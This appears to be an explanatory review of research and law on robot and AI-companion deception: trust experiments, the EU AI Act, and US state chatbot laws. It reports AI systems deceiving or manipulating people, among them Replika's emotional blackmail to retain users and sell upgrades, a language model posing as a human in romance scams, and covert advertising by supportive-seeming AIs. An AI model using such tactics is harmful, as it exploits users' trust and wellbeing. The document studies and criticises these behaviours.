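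Even playful deception can reduce trust in a robot. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitates street vendors who tease customers by pulling the cone away. They analysed data from 90 people, who each received an ice cream-shaped object once directly and once after a series of five tricks, in random order. After the tricks, participants reported more pleasure and engagement and rated the robot slightly more competent. But they also rated it less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe. The length of the tricks made no significant difference to these ratings.

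These results partly conflict with the idea that well-meant deception strengthens trust in the deceiver's goodwill, since benevolence ratings also fell. They also complicate Sætra's view that deception is betrayal only where people expected the truth, because trust fell even though the vendor's routine is recognisable as a performance. However, the researchers had not told participants to expect tricks, and a robot that keeps pulling an object away really is less reliable at handing it over. Each person also met the robot in only one session.

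Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025), in *Scammed By Robots*, tested whether distrust spreads from particular robots to robots in general. They had 48 people play a card-guessing game for chocolate coins with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One "shuffled" the cards and played against the participant, while the other gave advice. The adviser was right in all ten rounds for half the participants, but for the other half it was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so they lost their winnings. The two robots then turned towards each other and gestured in celebration.

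In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 people in the second group talked about the robots' intentions, and 16 of those 18 thought the robots had conspired to deceive them. This group also expressed more negative attitudes towards robots in general on all three scales of a standard questionnaire, so one wrong tip was enough to affect attitudes beyond the two robots. But the comparison group lost nothing and received only good advice, so some of the difference may come from losing the game. A third group whose adviser made an obvious, honest mistake would have helped separate the effect of losing from the effect of perceived deception. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the game and caution that the effect may be temporary.

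### Experiments on trust in people

There is much less evidence that a loss of trust in robots carries over to people. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Erel's group in which two robots left a participant out of a ball-tossing game. Excluded participants were afterwards more compliant with a human, apparently because they wanted to restore a sense of belonging. Bad treatment by robots can therefore affect how people deal with each other, but here it made them more accommodating. The experiment is only indirect evidence about deception and trust, because it studied exclusion and compliance.

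Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 3,552 people played economic games in pairs. Participants were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. The researchers observed no such drop when participants did not know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT. This is evidence against a simple version of pooling, in which the possibility of meeting a machine makes people wary of everyone. But the experiment did not first expose participants to a deceptive machine, the condition that matters for Sætra.

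*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found little harm from the presence of AI. People played cooperation games in groups, some with a teammate labelled as AI. Those with an AI-labelled teammate felt slightly less pressure to conform, but their general perceptions of fairness and trust were similar to those in groups without the label. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation better than the label did. The study leaves open what would happen if the AI teammate exploited the group.

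Deception that nobody notices may even increase trust for a time. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human and with a language model posing as one. They trusted the model more and complied with its request more often. Twenty of the 22 correctly identified the model, but only after the researchers revealed that one partner was a model. Individual learning cannot begin until the deception is revealed. Pooling then becomes more reasonable, because these people now know that they could not tell a machine from a person. This danger is greater in text than with a robot whose body shows that it is a machine.

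None of these experiments tested for spillover in Sætra's sense, where deception by a robot reduces a person's later trust in other people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a broader review, concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation, and that the outcome depends on how the machine behaves, its place in the group and the institutions around it.

### How technology changes the value of trust

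In *Technology and moral change*, published a year after Sætra's warning, Danaher and Sætra (2022) look more broadly at how technology changes what people consider good or right. They discuss truth and trust, which they regard as valuable both in themselves and because they are useful. They aim to imagine plausible futures rather than predict one.

They argue that digital technology makes truth harder to find and easier to do without. Fabricated images and the volume of information overwhelm the usual ways of checking facts, while online communities and virtual worlds let people avoid unwelcome facts. Truth then becomes less useful for many people's goals. But as truth becomes scarcer, some groups, such as online communities devoted to avoiding bias, may come to value it more for its own sake.

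Trust may change in a similar way. A traveller who once asked a stranger for directions now consults a digital map. As machines outperform people at more tasks, people would need to trust each other less often, and they may come to doubt human abilities in general, even where no machine is available. Yet choosing to trust a person when a machine would do shows greater respect, so trust could become more valuable as an expression of regard.

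In 2021, Sætra feared that people would lose trust because robots mislead them. According to the joint paper, people may also stop trusting each other because machines are so reliable. Trust could then decline even if no robot ever deceived anyone, and rules against deception would not prevent that decline.

The joint paper keeps the earlier concerns about deception but states them more cautiously. Danaher and Sætra write that people who recognise a deception may become less trusting, while those who miss it may carry on as before or trust too much, so society might polarise rather than become uniformly suspicious. They call the evolutionary change "more speculative". They also describe a possible effect that does not depend on their dispute about simulated emotion, since even someone who denies that social robots are deceptive can accept that the robots trigger responses once reserved for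 humans. People who learn social habits from robots may learn different habits from those other people would have taught them.

A final route is what Sætra calls robotomorphy, the tendency to attribute robot qualities to humans. People who see each other as machines may ask only whether others are reliable, as they would of a dishwasher. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments on a related question, whether machines with apparent social and emotional abilities change how people see and treat real humans. In the first, 195 people watched a video of a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour, and the researchers examined their willingness to mistreat human employees. The experiments concern dehumanisation rather than trust, but the effect they test does not require a robot to betray anyone.

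## Regulation, producers and public education

At the end of his article, Sætra discusses three remedies for robot deception: regulation, ethical conduct by producers, and public education. Designers have many incentives to make deceptive robots, so he expects self-regulation by the industry to fall short. He also thinks that human-like features are extremely hard to regulate and that the rules may never be perfect. He therefore wants researchers and the media to study the effects of deceptive robots and explain them to the public. He argues that people who understand these effects should be somewhat harder to deceive, and that their awareness will affect demand for such robots.

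Sætra does not call for a blanket ban or draft a rule. Since 2021, legislators in Europe and the United States have passed laws on AI systems that interact with people. They were responding to other concerns, such as fraud and the safety of minors, but their laws help show which kinds of deception a rule can prevent.

### Why producers have reason to deceive

Sætra bases his doubts about self-regulation on evidence that deception works, including Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments (2019) and Short and colleagues' study of a cheating robot (2010). Both studies predate today's chatbots, but Dvorak and colleagues' 2025 experiment with ChatGPT also suggests that openness can reduce the cooperation a producer wants.

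Companies that sell companionship have another reason to simulate feeling. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that the causes of these traits include optimising for engagement and "designing for believability", which means getting users to suspend their disbelief that a companion has emotions. They leave these hypotheses for others to test. But Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite recorded cases in which the companion chatbot Replika used emotional blackmail to keep users talking and to sell them upgrades.

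Producers also have a reason to be honest, since customers who catch a robot deceiving them may stop buying it. But this works only if customers notice, and partially deceived owners may have nothing to discover. The wider loss of trust that Sætra fears would also harm society, while each producer keeps the income from its own robots. A producer that gave up deceptive features alone could lose sales without preserving much trust. This is a stronger argument for regulation than the incentives alone, because it applies to well-meaning producers too. It may also help explain why some companies support rules that bind their competitors.

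### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers are the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name. The duty doesn't apply where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but not this one, as the law firm COBALT explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

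The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets under this duty. The Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly. Visible mechanical parts make a robot's nature more obvious, but a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal needs a disclosure. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. If users may become attached to a system, as with AI companions, the Commission expects periodic reminders. The system must also disclose its nature when someone asks about it or seems likely to be confused.

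These notices address full deception. They should work well for an adult who could otherwise mistake a synthetic voice for a human one. They are less likely to help someone like the old man with the robot seal. The Commission wants providers to adapt notices for vulnerable people, but a person with dementia may not understand a notice or soon forget it. The duty also covers only AI systems, so a simple mechanical toy is exempt even if a patient mistakes it for a living animal.

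Disclosure does much less to counter partial deception, because the person already knows the truth. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program", but still worried about what would become of the companion if the two could no longer talk.

American state laws have a similar limit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots partly by their anthropomorphic features and their ability to sustain a relationship, both of which are close to Sætra's concerns. But operators must tell adults that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours during continuing conversations. New York adopted similar transparency and safety provisions earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy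 Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). California's definition also requires a natural language interface, so it could cover a talking companion robot but not a robot seal that only moves and whimpers.

In September 2026, California's governor signed another law that sets time limits for minors who use chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit works whatever the child believes, so it can reduce exposure to partial deception where a notice cannot. But it is crude, because it cuts off helpful conversations along with manipulative ones.

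People can also know that a robot is a machine without knowing what it is doing, and Danaher considers concealing this worse than simulating feeling. Article 50(3) of the AI Act addresses one form of such concealment by requiring organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. A care home would therefore have to tell residents if its robot analysed their feelings. The Act exempts purely personal use from this duty, however, so an owner need not warn visitors that her robot at home analyses theirs.

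Users also wouldn't learn from either notice whose interests the robot serves. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) treats this as the main problem: people trust an AI that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own, for instance through covert advertising.

### What a rule on emotional cues would need

A law can reduce partial deception itself only by restricting the cues that cause it. Article 5 of the AI Act partly does this by banning subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. However, the ban applies only where significant harm is likely, for example to health or finances. *Recital 29* adds that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, and that common and legitimate commercial practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under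 the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission also requires a causal link.

This ban could cover a companion robot that manipulated a lonely owner into ruinous purchases, but probably not one whose sad face made its users slightly more suspicious of other people. Sætra is worried about small losses of trust that accumulate over years, and a threshold of significant harm is poorly suited to preventing them.

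Washington and Oregon have passed more specific rules for minors that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Operators will have to take measures to stop companions from falsely claiming to be human or sentient and from simulating emotional dependence, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). In Oregon, a chatbot must not simulate distress when a minor wants to end the conversation. Washington restricts excessive praise, imitating romance and prompting a minor to return for emotional support, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026).

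These rules can reduce partial deception because they apply even if the child knows that the companion is a machine. Oregon's rule on distress is the easiest to apply, since it specifies both the cue and the situation in which a chatbot must not use it. A rule against excessive praise is harder to follow, because good tutors also praise children and the operator must decide how much is too much. Oregon's rule concerns a chatbot's messages, but an equivalent for social robots would also have to cover posture, gaze and tone of voice, because a robot can appear to plead with a child to stay just by lowering its head.

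Sætra's definition of deception would be difficult to use in such a rule, because it depends on the effect on each user, and a maker needs to know before selling a robot whether its design is legal. Babel and colleagues suggest a more practical test, based on what a system claims about itself. They distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the system claims | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
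| 0 | No human-like features | Cleaning or delivery robots, for example |
| 1 | Human-like features, but it is open about being a machine | The standard for most uses |
| 2 | It also implies that it has intentions of its own | Only with a strong reason, such as better learning |
| 3 | It explicitly claims feelings or a self | Only in rare cases, such as life-or-death situations |

A maker could check most designs against these levels before selling them. But a robot at level 1 can still have a friendly face, and people may respond to that face subconsciously even as the robot tells them it is only a machine. The framework would therefore reduce partial deception but not end it. Babel and colleagues also cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency.

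Some simulated states are useful and mostly harmless. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) mention robots that hesitate before taking plates from a restaurant table, so that diners have time to react. The robots feel no uncertainty, but a rule against imitating it would deprive diners of that time. A broad ban could also rule out robots that help autistic children practise social interaction. Berzuk and colleagues describe a child who made more eye contact with a humanoid robot than with his teacher, but this was one child in one session of about 15 minutes, so it shows only that such designs deserve further study.

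Removing emotional features can cause harm. When the company behind Replika removed erotic conversation in 2023, users were so upset that it posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" had begun before the change. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions could instead end relationships with a positive story. They give the example of Tamagotchis, virtual pets from the 1990s, some of which found a partner and left when they grew up. A strict ban on simulated inner lives might forbid this fictional ending, although it could be kinder than an abrupt deletion.

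In 2025, California's governor objected that AB 1064, a bill to protect minors, restricted conversational AI too broadly, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Narrow rules like Oregon's leave many deceptive cues unregulated, but they are less likely to forbid useful ones.

### What education can change

Sætra claims that awareness can help people counter even partial deception. This can be true even though he considers subconscious responses involuntary, because people can still control what they do after such a response. An owner may be unable to avoid feeling sorry for a whimpering robot, but she can refuse to buy the upgrade it asks for. Education would then reduce the harm of partial deception more than it would reduce the deception itself.

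Berzuk and colleagues doubt that knowledge gives people this much control. They apply the standard of informed consent used in medicine and research, which requires people to both receive the information and understand what they are agreeing to. In their view, a robot can trigger social instincts even in someone who has been given a clear explanation. They cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a series of menial tasks. Almost half obeyed, although the participants knew they could quit at any time.

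This experiment is weaker evidence against education than it appears. Some participants said they obeyed because they thought robots couldn't respond to anything unexpected. They were treating the robot as a rigid machine rather than as a person, and better information about what it could do might have helped them stop.

Experience doesn't always correct people's expectations either. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda Sætra co-wrote with Aroyo, de Bruyne and others, deals with overtrust, which means expecting more of a robot than it can do. It describes a realistic emergency in which people tended to follow a robot rather than the emergency signs, even though the robot had already malfunctioned. Sætra and his colleagues call for educational programmes and ask whether passengers in autonomous vehicles should have to pass a test on the system's abilities. They also want legislators and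 judges to learn how these systems work. But they are proposing research and offer no evidence that such teaching reduces overtrust.

The agenda also complicates Sætra's case for education, because it suggests that deception could reduce overtrust as well as cause it. If a robot seems more human, people may expect it to make mistakes and so rely on it less. A designer might therefore give a robot a misleading appearance to make people more careful, while teachers tried to help them see through it.

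Education could also contribute to the problem Sætra wants to prevent. If people learn only that friendly signals are often false, they may become more suspicious of each other, so teachers would need to make clear that the warning applies to robots and not to friends.

It is also uncertain whether awareness would reduce demand. Knox and colleagues cite a survey estimate that 52 per cent of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025. Many of them presumably know that they are talking to a machine and like it anyway. Education may have more effect on parents and care home managers, who often decide whether to buy a robot without being attached to it themselves. But Berzuk and colleagues point out that parents who think their child needs a robot may feel obliged to accept whatever terms the company sets.

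For this reason, Berzuk and colleagues reject a "buyer beware" approach. They compare robot makers to businesses that serve alcohol, which must take steps to protect their customers because they profit from drinking that lowers inhibitions. Robot makers that profit from lowering people's guard would have a similar duty. This fits Sætra's view that humans are responsible for what robots do, and it gives producers obligations that don't depend on their goodwill. Berzuk and colleagues accept that social robots will always mislead people to some extent, but suggest that designers could limit this to matters that have little effect on whether someone chooses to interact with the robot. A companion robot could then keep its friendly face but would have to make clear when it was recording.
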